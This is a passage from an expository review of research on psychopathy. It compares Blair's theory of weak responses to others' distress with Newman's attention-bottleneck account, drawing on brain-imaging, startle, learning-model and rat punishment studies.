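The finding suggests another possible cause of the learning problem. In the simplest form of Blair's model, the boy with the toy truck sees the girl's frightened face and is not much affected by it. On Dadds's account, he may hardly look at her eyes, so the signal never fully reaches him. Either would make r smaller in the learning formula, so he would learn little from hitting her. But parents could address the second problem by getting the child to look. Blair's model also allows for both problems, since a normal amygdala helps draw attention to emotional things.

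Some results fit Dadds's account less well. *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* cites a 2019 study by Mowle and colleagues, in which people with higher psychopathic traits spent less time looking at emotional faces but recognized the emotions just as accurately. Also, a boy who names fear correctly after being told to look at the eyes may feel no more for the frightened person than he did before.

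Trials that teach children to recognize emotions give some idea of whether better recognition changes behavior. In a 2012 study, Dadds and colleagues randomly assigned 195 children to the usual treatment with or without lessons in recognizing emotions. The children were about ten years old on average, and clinics were treating them for various behavioral and emotional problems. The lessons made no clear difference across the whole group. But children with high callous-unemotional traits did better on both empathy and conduct problems with the lessons than without them.

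That is encouraging for these children, who did relatively poorly with the usual treatment alone. It is weaker support for the theory, because there was little sign that the lessons had made the children better at recognizing emotions. The lessons also involved parents, so the children may have benefited from spending time with their parents. Because the benefit appeared in only one subgroup, another trial is needed to confirm it. Hubble and colleagues later trained young offenders to recognize negative emotions and reported that their later crimes were less serious, but the offenders had not been selected for callousness.

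### Fearful faces in the scanner

Brain scans can show a weak response even in someone who correctly names the emotion on every face. Four groups of results from 2008 to 2012 became the main evidence that callous young people respond weakly to other people's fear, and each ruled out a different alternative explanation.

In *Reduced Amygdala Response to Fearful Expressions in Children and Adolescents* (2008), Marsh, Blair and colleagues scanned 36 people aged 10 to 17. Twelve had disruptive behavior and callous-unemotional traits, 12 had ADHD and 12 were healthy. The amygdala responded less to fearful faces in the callous-unemotional group than in either of the other groups, but the groups did not differ in their responses to angry or neutral faces. Since the ADHD group responded normally, ADHD is unlikely to explain the result.

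Alice Jones and colleagues studied younger children, with an average age of about 12, in *Amygdala Hypoactivity to Fearful Faces in Boys With Conduct Problems* (2009). They compared 17 boys who had conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits with 13 other boys of similar age and intelligence. The right amygdala responded less to fearful faces in the first group. Years of drug use or prison can hardly explain a difference in children this young, but the study had no group with conduct problems and low callous-unemotional traits, so either the conduct problems or the callousness could account for the difference.

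Essi Viding and colleagues (2012) scanned 30 boys with conduct problems, half of them high in callous-unemotional traits, and a healthy comparison group. Each fearful face appeared for a few hundredths of a second or less before a calm face replaced it, which was too brief for most people to notice and left the boys no time to decide to look away. The boys with high callous-unemotional traits had weaker amygdala responses than the other boys with conduct problems, as Blair predicted, even though the two groups behaved similarly.

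Stuart White, Blair and colleagues published two experiments in 2012. In one, they varied how much attention participants had to give to another task while faces were on the screen. If callous young people simply concentrate harder on the task, the brain regions that control attention should be more active in them than in healthy participants. The researchers found a weaker amygdala response to fearful faces in the callous group when the task was easy, but no sign of extra activity in the attention regions. However, the groups weren't well matched. *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems* (Berluti, Ploe and Marsh, 2023) reports that one of the two experiments compared 17 young people with an average IQ of 91 with 19 healthy ones with an average of 110.

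All these samples are small, so Berluti and colleagues combined 23 brain-imaging studies of emotion, covering 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 without. When they looked only at the amygdala, they found that the right amygdala responded less to fearful faces in those with conduct problems. They found no difference for fearful faces when they searched the whole brain and corrected for the number of places they had checked.

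The amygdala also responded weakly to unpleasant pictures in general, not just to faces, which again suggests that the problem is broader than one with distress. The weakness did not increase with callous-unemotional traits, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

That last result is weaker evidence against Blair than it seems. Only five studies contributed to the amygdala analysis for fearful faces. Berluti and colleagues compared each study's average callousness score with its average brain response, but those scores ranged only from 68% to 74% of the maximum, so a real link with callousness would be very hard to see. Viding's direct comparison of callous and less callous boys is better suited to the question, although it is smaller.

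Other direct comparisons conflict with Viding's. *Attentional Orientation Patterns toward Emotional Faces* cites Dotterer and colleagues' study of adolescents with milder problems, in which callous-unemotional traits were unrelated to the amygdala's response to fearful or angry faces. Meffert, White and Blair point to research suggesting that the usual link between callousness and a weak amygdala response may not hold in young people who have been through serious trauma. If a sample includes many such people, they could obscure the link in the rest.

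Fearful faces are also ambiguous, which a larger sample would not fix. A frightened face shows that someone is suffering, but it can also signal a nearby threat. A boy with little fear might respond weakly because he ignores the warning, even if he cares about the person. Sad faces, or someone else's pain, would distinguish Blair's model from low fear more clearly.

### Imagining someone else's pain

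In 2013 Jean Decety and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at pictures of painful accidents to hands and feet, such as a finger caught in a door. The men had to imagine the accident happening sometimes to themselves and sometimes to somebody else. 37 men scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, 40 scored 20 or less and 44 scored in between.

When the men with high scores imagined the pain as their own, regions usually involved in pain, including the anterior insula and the amygdala, responded strongly. When they imagined it as another person's, these regions responded less, and their activity was less closely linked with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These responses were weakest in men with high Factor 1 scores. The high-scoring men also had more activity than the other men in the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards.

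This result separates the two theories better than most of the evidence. The pictures were the same in both conditions, so the men must have understood them, and their response to their own pain looked normal. A general lack of fear would have weakened their responses to both their own pain and other people's. Decety and colleagues suggest that the striatal response might mean some men enjoyed the thought of others' pain. That is possible, but the striatum is also active in many situations that don't involve pleasure, and nobody asked the men what they felt.

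In a second study that year, Decety's group showed 80 prisoners scenes of people in pain without asking them to imagine anything. Men with psychopathy again had weaker responses than the other prisoners in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but they had stronger responses in the insula. The stronger insula response may not mean that they shared the pain more, because the insula also becomes active when people notice something important, so its activity probably doesn't reflect only shared pain. The prefrontal result is more consistent, since it appeared in both studies. In Blair's model, it would mean that another person's pain has less influence on how these men value the available choices.

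The evidence in young people is thinner. Berluti and colleagues found only three suitable imaging studies of pain, which included 59 participants with conduct problems. They expected weaker responses in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, but the differences that remained after statistical correction were in the temporal pole and the cerebellum.

### How measurement changes the answer

When prison studies that use PCL-R ratings disagree with questionnaire studies of the public, the cause could be the measure or the sample. Using both measures on the same people is one way to find out, but few researchers have done this. A search up to March 2023 found 80 relevant studies with PCL ratings, but only two also reported a questionnaire. The researchers who ran the search asked the other research teams for unpublished scores and ended up with eight studies.

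Across eight studies, psychopathy had almost no relationship with performance on emotional tasks. The correlation was −0.03 for PCL ratings and 0.03 for questionnaires. For Factor 1, where a theory of callousness would predict the clearest effect, the correlations were 0.002 and 0.02 respectively. But only three of the studies tested whether people could identify emotions. The others used tasks such as gambling, controlling one's own feelings or fear conditioning, so the result is weak evidence about responses to distress.

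How researchers measure empathy seems to matter more. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* combines questionnaire measures of empathy from 72 articles, with 15,016 participants. People with more psychopathic traits described themselves as less empathic, with a correlation of −0.31. This is much stronger than the correlations on tasks, perhaps partly because psychopathy and empathy questionnaires cover some of the same things.

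Ramos, Lomba and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women*, gave questionnaires to 144 men and 113 women in Portuguese prisons. The sample is valuable because this research rarely includes women. "Emotional" here refers to people's own emotions, and those with more psychopathic traits reported more trouble with them. The link was strongest for the affective traits. Psychopathy scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in reported trouble after the researchers allowed for age, education and similar differences. The researchers found no evidence that the link differed between men and women.

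But the questionnaire asked people about their own emotions, such as whether they bottled them up or lost control of them, and not about how they felt when someone else was upset. So the study doesn't test Blair's theory, though a reader who saw only the title might think it supports him. The most consistent result was that people with more psychopathic traits had more difficulty controlling strong feelings, which doesn't sound like the shallow emotion described in the PCL-R.

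### Whether distress teaches

The evidence so far covers two steps in Blair's theory. People with psychopathic traits are slightly worse at recognizing distress, and their bodies and brains often respond to it less. The third step is that they therefore fail to learn which actions hurt people. This seems reasonable, since the learning formula predicts less learning from a smaller r, but a weak response doesn't prove it. Twenty weak responses may be enough to teach a child that hitting is unpleasant, if he learns well from each one. The cause could also run the other way, since a boy who often hurts others for some other reason will see a lot of crying and may get used to it.

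Marsh's group has come closer to linking the brain response with behavior. In 2014 they found that the weak amygdala response to fearful faces statistically accounted for part of the link between callous-unemotional traits and goal-directed aggression in young people with conduct problems. But they measured everything at about the same time, so they could not tell whether the weak response came first.

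Some experiments in the 1970s did try to teach people through another person's distress. Prisoners watched a man who seemed to receive an electric shock after a signal. In ordinary observers, the signal can come to cause sweating, even though they never get a shock. Aniskiewicz (1979) used this procedure and reported weaker skin responses in men with psychopathy. The procedure fits the Pavlovian part of the theory well, but the prisoners weren't hurting anyone, so they had no action to learn to avoid. These experiments also came before the PCL-R, so it is hard to say how similar the men were to those in later studies.

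Newer experiments let people affect what happens to someone else. Patricia Lockwood and colleagues (2016) asked healthy volunteers to choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which was more likely to earn points worth money. Sometimes the volunteer kept the money, sometimes a stranger got it and sometimes nobody did. The researchers fitted a version of the learning formula to the choices and found that, on average, people had a higher learning rate when earning for themselves than for the stranger. Those who described themselves as more empathic learned faster for the stranger than less empathic people did.

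Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues (2020) used painful shocks instead of money. Healthy men had to learn which symbol would spare them, or another person, a shock, and they made better choices for the other person than for themselves. The task can therefore measure how well someone learns to avoid hurting others, and ordinary people are good at it. Neither experiment tested people with psychopathy. Blair's model would predict that in this task they learn to avoid their own shocks normally, or only slightly less well, but are much worse at learning to avoid the other person's. The low-fear account would predict that they have trouble mainly with learning to avoid their own.

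In a doctoral thesis at the University of New South Wales, Maretti tested whether making an opponent's distress easier to notice would make people less aggressive. It should help if people with psychopathic traits hurt others partly because they overlook signs of distress, as Dadds's work on the eyes might suggest. But in participants with high psychopathic traits, making the distress more obvious either had no effect or made them more aggressive. If another person's distress leaves someone unmoved, r is close to zero, and pointing it out will teach him little. If seeing it makes him more aggressive, r may even be positive, which would mean the distress is a reward to him.

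## Experiments that change what people attend to

Maretti's result counts against the idea that people with psychopathic traits simply overlook signs of distress. Newman's theory is more specific, because its prediction depends on what a person is already trying to do when such a sign appears. He and his colleagues tested it by giving prisoners different tasks while keeping the threat the same. Prisoners with psychopathy seemed fearless during some tasks and reacted like other prisoners during the rest.

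### Fixed on a goal

Most people can be busy with one thing and still react to another. A man running for a train may slow down when a woman beside him stumbles, even though he wasn't watching her. Newman calls this brief shift of attention from a goal to something else that matters "response modulation". In 1980 he and Ethan Gorenstein proposed that people with psychopathy are bad at it.

In the strongest form of the theory, people with psychopathy are fully able to feel fear and learn from punishment, but once they are pursuing a goal, they barely process anything that isn't part of it. A mugger might see that his victim is terrified and remember his last arrest if asked, but neither affects what he does while he is after the wallet.

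The theory also predicts difficulty with neutral information, because it isn't specifically about emotion. In some situations it predicts that people with psychopathy will do better than others. *Impaired Integration in Psychopathy* (Hamilton, Hiatt Racer and Newman, 2015) describes an experiment by Zeier, Maxwell and Newman in which prisoners responded to a target while nearby items called for a different response. Such conflict usually slows people down. When a cue showed the men where to look, the conflict affected those with psychopathy less than it did other prisoners. Without a cue, it affected both groups equally. Low fear can't explain this, because nothing in the task was frightening.

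### Watching the color or the letter

In *Attention moderates the fearlessness of psychopathic offenders*, Newman, Curtin and colleagues (2010) used the startle test with 125 prisoners. Red or green letters, in upper or lower case, flashed on a screen for 400 milliseconds each. The men knew that a shock might follow a red letter but never a green one. The researchers compared how hard the men blinked after red and green letters.

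In one condition, the men reported each letter's color, so they were watching for the threat. In another, they reported whether the letter was upper or lower case. In a third, they reported whether it matched the letter two places earlier, which takes much more concentration. Men with psychopathy had a normal startle response when they reported the color. In the other two conditions, which the researchers combined because the results were similar, their response was weaker than other prisoners'.

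The men had to look at the letter in every condition, so they can't have missed the red by looking elsewhere, the way Dadds's callous boys may have missed fear in people's eyes. The experiment also didn't require them to learn anything about the shocks, so it tests only whether people respond to a danger they already know about.

In *Psychopathic traits moderate the interaction between cognitive and affective processing*, Dvorak-Bertsch, Curtin and colleagues (2009) had already found a similar pattern in university students. Students high in fearless dominance, a trait much like boldness, had weaker startle responses only when their task drew attention away from the threat. The prison result matters more, though, because boldness is a different trait from callousness.

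Arielle Baskin-Sommers, John Curtin and Newman then examined the timing in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011). They showed 87 other prisoners a colored box and a letter, one just before the other. A red box meant a possible shock. The men with psychopathy had weaker startle responses in only one of the four conditions, when they had to report the letter's case and the letter came first. When the box came first, they reacted normally, even though they still had to report the letter's case.

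The researchers concluded that psychopathy involves an early attention bottleneck, which blocks whatever comes next once a person has focused on something relevant to their goal. But when the box came first and the men had to report the letter, those with both high psychopathy scores and a high working memory capacity also had weaker startle responses. The researchers suggest that these men could concentrate on the letter task well enough to ignore the box. That sounds more like strong concentration than a bottleneck that depends on which item comes first.

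### The same task in a scanner

Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2013), in *The interplay of attention and emotion*, repeated the box-and-letter task with 24 prisoners with psychopathy and 25 without, this time scanning their brains. Either the box or the letter appeared alone for a fifth of a second, and then both appeared together for another fifth. A shock to the ankle followed one red box in five. The researchers reported that, as they had predicted, the psychopathy group had a weaker amygdala response only when the men had to report the letter and it came first.

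The result looks less clear in the table's averages. Each figure is the amygdala's response to the red box minus its response to the green one, as a percentage change in the scanner signal. A positive number means the amygdala responded more strongly to the threat.

| Task | First item | Psychopathy group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the letter's case | Letter | −0.098 | −0.001 |
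| Report the letter's case | Box | +0.030 | −0.026 |
| Report the box's color | Letter | −0.006 | +0.003 |
| Report the box's color | Box | +0.019 | −0.118 |

In the first row, the amygdala responded about equally to the two boxes in the comparison prisoners, but less to the red box than to the green one in the men with psychopathy. The comparison prisoners therefore showed no response to threat that the men with psychopathy lacked. In the last row, the comparison prisoners' amygdala responded significantly less to the red box than to the green one, even though they were watching for red. This makes it hard to treat amygdala activity in this task as a measure of fear.

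Larson and colleagues say they had not expected such weak responses to threat. They note that a review of similar experiments found no consistent amygdala response in healthy people either, and that demanding tasks tend to reduce amygdala activity. They also rely on the earlier startle experiment, which used the same task and found nearly the same difference between groups. Relying on that experiment is reasonable, but it means the startle results support the theory better than the brain scans do.

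The scans also suggest that the bottleneck might be in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, a region toward the side of the frontal lobe that helps people select what is relevant to a task. In the condition with the predicted difference, this region was more active in the men with psychopathy than in the comparison group. The more active it was in these men, the weaker their amygdala response, with correlations from −0.44 to −0.73 in three parts of the region. None of these correlations was significant in the comparison group.

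Activity in this region statistically accounted for most of the difference in amygdala response between the groups. But the researchers measured both at the same time, so a weak amygdala response might instead have made it easier to concentrate on the letter. They also chose the brain areas for this analysis because the groups differed there, which tends to exaggerate such links.

### Blair's objections

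Blair also thinks attention matters, but he explains the results differently. In his account, items on a screen compete for processing. Items have an advantage if they are relevant to the task, and the amygdala gives emotional items an advantage too. If the amygdala responds weakly, a frightening item will often be processed less than whatever the person is working on.

Suppose the task adds 5 points to whichever item the men must report, and the amygdala adds 6 points to the red box in ordinary men but only 3 in men with psychopathy. When the men must report the letter, the box wins 6 to 5 in ordinary men and loses 5 to 3 in men with psychopathy. When they must report the box, it wins 11 to 0 in ordinary men and 8 to 0 in men with psychopathy. If the startle response depends mainly on which item wins, a weak amygdala would produce the main pattern Newman found. The timing results are harder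 to explain this way, unless the item that appears first also gets extra points.

Newman's theory doesn't require a weak amygdala. In his version, the red box gets 6 points in everyone, but the task adds 8 points to the letter in men with psychopathy. White, Marsh and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced amygdala response in youths with disruptive behavior disorders and psychopathic traits*, found no sign of the extra activity in attention regions that his theory would require. Newman's explanation was a fair challenge to earlier studies by Blair's own group, in which callous young people had to judge whether each face was male or female. They might have ignored the expressions because they were concentrating on each face's sex.

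White and colleagues had participants judge whether lines beside faces were parallel. The callous group's amygdala response was weaker only when the task was easy. White's team took the lack of a difference during the hard task as evidence against an attention bottleneck.

Larson and colleagues reply that a hard task leaves everyone with little attention for the faces, so the groups could hardly differ on it. They consider the easy task the better test, and argue that its result fits the bottleneck theory because the faces were irrelevant to the task. They are right about the hard task, but Blair also predicts a weak amygdala response to irrelevant faces, so the easy task doesn't favor either side. The remaining disagreement is about the attention regions, where White found no extra activity in adolescents and Larson found some in adult prisoners.

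In *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment*, Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues (2017) found that fearful faces did not draw attention faster in people with elevated psychopathic traits. Both theories can accommodate this result. On Blair's theory, the amygdala may have done too little to draw attention to the faces, while on Newman's, the people may have been absorbed in their task.

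Newman's response modulation theory has more trouble explaining experiments in which the unpleasant event was already the main focus. The offenders in Rothemund's study had only faces to look at, and their startle response to the face that signalled the unpleasant event was still weak. Hamilton and colleagues concede that the theory has traditionally had difficulty with such cases when the emotional information is complex.

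A 2015 meta-analysis of research on response modulation, by Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld, found that people with more psychopathic traits tended to show the predicted difficulties, but the average link was only small to moderate. Newman and Baskin-Sommers disputed the analysis, partly over which tasks test the theory. Even a strong average link would not settle the argument with Blair, because he also expects people with psychopathy to do badly on some of the main tasks, such as passive avoidance.

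### From attention to integration

Hamilton and colleagues revised the theory to try to solve both problems. They propose that people with psychopathy have trouble rapidly combining the parts of a complex scene, which they call impaired integration. When the boy from Blair's example snatches the toy truck, he sees the truck, the girl's face and his own hand at nearly the same moment. Most children would connect them at once. A child with impaired integration might take them in one after another, and start playing with the truck before he connects her expression with what he did.

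On this account, people can fail to use even information they are attending to if it is complicated and they have little time. Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman showed prisoners new and familiar pictures. Men with psychopathy had the weak startle responses typical of psychopathy when they saw new unpleasant pictures, but normal responses to familiar ones, presumably because familiar pictures take less work to process. Blair's model doesn't obviously predict this, since a picture of an injury should be no more upsetting the second time.

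In another study, Glass and Newman asked prisoners to remember emotional and neutral words. The men with psychopathy remembered the emotional words better, as most people do. But on a surprise test of details such as each word's color and position, emotion improved their memory less than it improved other prisoners' memory. They had apparently registered the emotional words but linked them less strongly to those details.

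Hamilton and colleagues also propose that a child who makes fewer connections between events would use the pathways between distant brain networks less, so those pathways would develop poorly over time. Callousness would then result partly from weak links between networks involved in emotion and the rest of the brain. They expect the networks for deliberate control to develop normally, which would let an adult connect events if he tried.

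They cite a study by Philippi and colleagues that found fewer connections between brain networks in psychopathy, but they acknowledge that nobody has established the theory's basic claims. The revision also makes the theory harder to refute. If a deficit appears when someone is watching the threat, a supporter can say the scene was too complex, unless researchers define complexity before the experiment.

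### Asking people to empathize

If men with psychopathy can respond to other people's feelings but usually don't, asking them to do so should strengthen their response. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues tested this by scanning the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched short films of hands. Some films showed hands caressing each other, and others showed one hand hurting another. The men first watched without instructions, then watched again while trying to feel what one of the people in the film felt. Finally, the researchers did similar things to the men's own hands to see how each man's brain responded when he felt them himself.

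Without instructions, the offenders' brains responded less than the other men's in regions that were also active when they felt the touch or pain themselves. With the instruction, the difference shrank, though reviewers differ on how much. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* describes the offenders' activity as still reduced, but less so, while *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports that the overlap with activity during their own pain became similar to the other men's.

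The result supports Newman's view that people with psychopathy are capable of the response, though the men had no competing goal the first time they watched the films, so they may simply not have bothered to empathize. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* also distinguishes being unable to respond from not responding. It found that people with psychopathy produced a variety of emotional responses when researchers asked them to try.

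Other studies suggest that instructions have limits. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety asked 121 prisoners to imagine another person in pain, and those with high psychopathy scores still responded weakly. The experiment had no condition in which the men simply watched, so the instruction may have strengthened their responses without bringing them up to the level of the other prisoners. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes a study by Casey and colleagues in which violent offenders with higher Factor 1 scores were less able to increase their responses when asked to view unpleasant pictures with empathy.

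Nobody knows whether empathizing when asked to changes how someone behaves later. A man could imagine his own hand caught in a door to please a researcher and still feel nothing the next time he hurts someone.

### Someone else's viewpoint

Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) studied 106 male prisoners to test whether people with psychopathy notice what others can see even when they have no reason to. The men saw a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, some of which could be behind the figure. They had to report how many dots either they or the figure could see.

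Most people take longer to report the number they see if the figure sees a different number, as though they couldn't help considering the figure's viewpoint. The figure's viewpoint interfered less for men with higher psychopathy scores. When these men had to report what the figure saw, their own viewpoint interfered about as much as it did for other men. They could take another viewpoint when the task required it, but apparently did so less automatically.

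Nobody in the picture was frightened or in pain, so Blair's model does not obviously predict this result. The result fits Newman's theory well, since the figure's view was irrelevant to the men's goal. However, some psychologists think the figure works like an arrow that directs attention to one wall. If so, the task measures how easily an irrelevant cue distracts someone. That would still fit Newman's theory, but it has less to do with considering other people.

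### Training attention

If the problem is attention, practice at noticing things outside the main task might help. In 2015 Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman reported a trial in which prisoners did computer exercises once a week for six weeks. One set trained the men to notice context, such as a change in the rules, and the other trained them to control their reactions to emotional events. The researchers designed the first set for men with psychopathy and the second for men who were impulsive and emotionally reactive, then gave some men in each group the exercises designed for the other.

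Men who did the exercises designed for their own problem improved more than men who did the mismatched exercises, including on some tasks they had not practiced. Men in both conditions spent time at a computer with the researchers, so any advantage of the matching exercises is unlikely to have come from the attention or the break from prison routine. *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*, a summary from Curtin's laboratory, calls the evidence preliminary. The trial measured performance in the laboratory and did not show that the men treated anyone better or committed fewer crimes after release.

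The startle experiments show that changing the task can make the difference between prisoners disappear. They do not rule out the possibility that the emotional signal is weak and extra attention makes up for it, and most of them come from one research group. It is therefore too strong to say, as the same summary does, that the group has "convincingly demonstrated" that reduced fear in psychopathy results from a problem with attention.

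### Not learning or not noticing

The learning formula helps explain why these theories have been so hard to separate. Suppose a player learns at the ordinary rate (α = 0.2) and feels the full loss of 10 points, but is so intent on winning that he registers only a quarter of his losses, at random. On average, his estimate will be −4.0 after ten losses and −9.2 after fifty. The slow learner, who notices every loss but has a learning rate of 0.05, reaches the same values, so researchers could not tell the two apart by their average errors in an ordinary task.

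If something makes all three players notice every loss, the inattentive player learns as fast as anyone else, while the slow learner and the muted learner do no better than before. In a study by Schultz and colleagues, prisoners learned which pattern was dangerous while constantly rating the chance of a shock. That result seems to fit the inattentive player better than the other two. But those men were learning about their own pain, and Blair's theory is mainly about other people's pain.

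Lengersdorff's task, in which people learn which symbol spares someone else a shock, could provide a better test. Researchers could give it to prisoners with high and low Factor 1 scores, sometimes asking them to report the other person's expression after every choice and at other times telling them to concentrate on winning money. Later, all the prisoners would choose again with money at stake, but nobody would ask them about expressions.

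If men with psychopathy learned normally when they had to report the expression, and kept sparing the other person in the final test, inattention during learning would be the better explanation. If they named every expression correctly but still learned less than the other prisoners, the distress itself must be a weak teaching signal for them. They might also learn normally and correctly say which symbol hurts the other person, but choose it anyway once money was at stake. The researchers would then need to remind them of the shock just before they chose. Newman would expect the reminder to make them spare the other person, while someone who knew about the pain and didn't mind it would still take the money.

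## Computer models and animal studies of punishment learning

A man who keeps choosing a symbol that gives someone else a shock may not mind the other person's pain, or he may not have learned that his choice causes it. The same two explanations are possible when he keeps making choices that bring him losses. Psychologists have tried to tell them apart in two ways. Some fit a learning formula to a person's choices, trial by trial, to estimate how quickly they learn and how much each outcome matters to them. Others started with rats, because researchers can control almost all of a rat's rewards and punishments. None of these experiments tested people with psychopathy, though one simulation was based on prisoners' results. The findings suggest what might go wrong in psychopathy, but researchers still have to test each suggestion in offenders.

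### Four reasons for carrying on

A clerk who keeps parking in the same illegal spot despite being fined may be so rich that the fines hardly bother him. He may dislike them but need many before he changes his habits. The spot may save him such a long walk that he thinks it's worth the money. Or the fines may arrive by mail weeks later, and he may believe they're for parking on another street.

To separate the first two reasons, psychologists add one number to the learning formula:

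V ← V + α(ρr − V)

The new number, ρ (rho), is the person's sensitivity to the outcome. At ρ = 1, he feels a fine at full strength. At ρ = 0.3, a $100 fine affects him as a $30 fine would at ρ = 1. The table shows what three people learn from a punishment of −1 if they start with no expectations.

| Learner | V after 5 punishments | V after 50 punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (α = 0.3, ρ = 1) | −0.83 | −1.00 |
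| Low sensitivity (α = 0.3, ρ = 0.3) | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Slow (α = 0.05, ρ = 1) | −0.23 | −0.92 |

After five punishments, the second and third learners are as hard to tell apart by their errors as the muted and slow learners described earlier. More experience would help the slow learner a lot, but the low-sensitivity learner would need a punishment more than three times as large to reach the same value as the other learners.

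A longer task would distinguish the two learners, and so would stopping the punishment. If each gets five fines and then parks free five times, the low-sensitivity learner's value returns almost to zero (−0.04) because he learns at the ordinary rate, while the slow learner's value is still −0.18. Reversal tasks could therefore help distinguish the two if researchers measure how quickly people change their choices as well as how many errors they make.

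Neither α nor ρ covers the clerk's other two reasons. If the spot is worth +1.5 to him, he'll keep parking there even when he fully expects a fine worth −1. The formula also assumes that he changes the value of the action that got him fined. If he blames the other street, he'll learn to avoid that street, even if he hates fines and learns as fast as anyone.

### Fitting the formula to people's choices

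To estimate α and ρ, researchers find the pair that makes a person's actual choices most likely. People don't always pick the option they think is best, so researchers also need a rule that turns the options' values into choice probabilities. Under the usual rule, someone choosing between a safe option worth 0 and a bad one worth −1 picks the bad one 27% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, the bad option is worth only −0.3, and the person picks it 43% of the time. A bored volunteer who pressed keys at random would make similar choices, so a low estimate of ρ doesn't always mean that someone barely feels the outcome.

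In *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, Brazil, Hunt and colleagues (2013) fitted a model to the choices of 36 women from the general public. On each of 290 turns, the women chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which would pay. They could judge which color was more likely to be right from recent turns and from a partner's advice. The advice actually came from the computer and was reliable at some times and not at others.

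This model estimated how much each woman acted on what she knew about the odds, not how fast she learned them. It assumed that all the women kept track of the odds well. Suppose a woman has correctly learned that blue is right 70% of the time. If she gives this knowledge a weight of 1, she chooses as if the figure were 55%, and if she gives it a weight of 10, as if it were 88%.

Women who described themselves as more fearless or less anxious relied less on which color had been rewarded before, with correlations of about −0.35. Those who described themselves as less anxious, or as good at charming and manipulating people, relied less on the advice. With 36 people, these estimates are imprecise, and the true correlations could be close to zero. The questionnaire's Coldheartedness scale, which comes closest to measuring callousness, was not among the best predictors of how much people used past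 rewards or advice. The task also had no punishment, so the study mainly suggests that bold people may make less use of what they know, which is different from learning poorly.

Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, tested how students learn from both wins and losses. The students saw four abstract pictures 60 times each. Two pictures offered a chance to win 10 yen, and two threatened a loss of 10 yen. In each pair, students had to press a key for one picture and hold back for the other. The right response worked only 80% of the time. For their first experiment, the researchers selected 43 students with high or low scores for callous and manipulative traits, and left out the most anxious. The high- and low-scoring groups made about the same number of errors.

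The two groups did differ in their learning rates. The model gave each student one rate for outcomes that were better than expected and another for outcomes that were worse. After an actual loss, high and low scorers learned at nearly the same rate (0.16 and 0.15). When an expected loss didn't happen, high scorers learned more slowly, with an average rate of 0.33 compared with 0.49 for low scorers. If a student expects −0.6 and loses nothing, V would rise to about −0.4 at the high scorers' rate and about −0.3 at the low scorers' rate.

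High scorers therefore seemed to learn normally from punishment but more slowly from avoiding it. This isn't what we would expect if losses simply bothered them less. Oba and colleagues suggest that the slower learning didn't hurt high scorers' performance because the wrong response also went unpunished 20% of the time. Someone who learns quickly from avoiding punishment may overvalue a wrong response that went unpunished by chance.

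The second experiment, with 55 students not selected for their traits, only partly replicated this result. Overall, callous traits were almost uncorrelated with learning from avoided losses (a correlation of −0.06). A link appeared only among students with few impulsive traits. The researchers tested 21 combinations of traits and model estimates in this way, so we would expect about one to be significant by chance, and three were. Their conclusion that the finding appeared in both experiments is too strong.

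Students with more impulsive traits learned faster from wins, but only if they had little anxiety. Among students with more callous traits, the anxious ones learned faster from losses. Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, combined earlier studies and also found higher learning rates for punishment in patients than in controls. Newman's passive avoidance results also depended on anxiety, so a model of punishment learning in offenders would probably need to account for it.

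Oba's experiments can't show whether losses matter less to people with callous traits. The best-fitting model used the same ρ for wins and losses, so if a student felt losses at half strength and wins at full strength, the model could not measure that difference separately. This shared ρ did not differ with callous traits. The researchers also tested separate values of ρ for wins and losses, but the second value didn't improve the fit enough to justify adding it.

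Few studies have modeled more severe groups. According to Oba and colleagues, Blair's group simulated the results of its own 2004 passive avoidance experiment with prisoners. When the simulation had weak connections between the numbers on the screen and punishment, it reproduced the errors of the men with psychopathy. This shows that weak connections could cause such errors, as Blair proposed, but another fault might cause them too. The researchers did not report how the men differed in learning rate or sensitivity.

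In 2013, Stuart White and colleagues used a learning model to analyze brain scans of adolescents with conduct problems. These adolescents showed weaker brain activity tracking the expected value of their choices than other young people did. In 2023, van de Groep and colleagues noted that studies using such models had still covered only adolescents, so little was known about how the brains of young adults with psychopathic traits learn from rewards and punishments.

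### Rats that fear the shock but keep pressing

If a rat fears shocks but keeps pressing the lever that causes them, low fear can't explain why. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues (2019) looked for such rats by measuring fear, reward-seeking and punishment learning in the same 48 animals. The rats first learned to press two levers for food. Later, pressing one lever also switched on a signal, such as a tone, that ended in a foot shock. This happened at most about once a minute. The other lever switched on a harmless signal, and both levers still gave food.

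A rat that feared the shock would press less while the danger signal was on, and if it also knew which lever caused the shock, it would press that lever less the rest of the time too. Fifteen rats clearly avoided the dangerous lever, while the other 33 avoided it much less. Yet the two groups were about equally afraid of the danger signal, and they had pressed about equally often for food before the shocks began. The researchers had strengthened the shock for rats that kept pressing, so the 33 had not received milder shocks.

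The insensitive rats pressed both levers slightly less than before, as rats do when shocks come regardless of their behavior. If they had wanted the food too much to care about the shocks, they should have kept pressing at the old rate. The researchers concluded that these rats hadn't connected the shock with the lever, but couldn't rule out that they had made the connection and couldn't stop pressing. However, the same rats did hold back when they heard or saw the danger signal.

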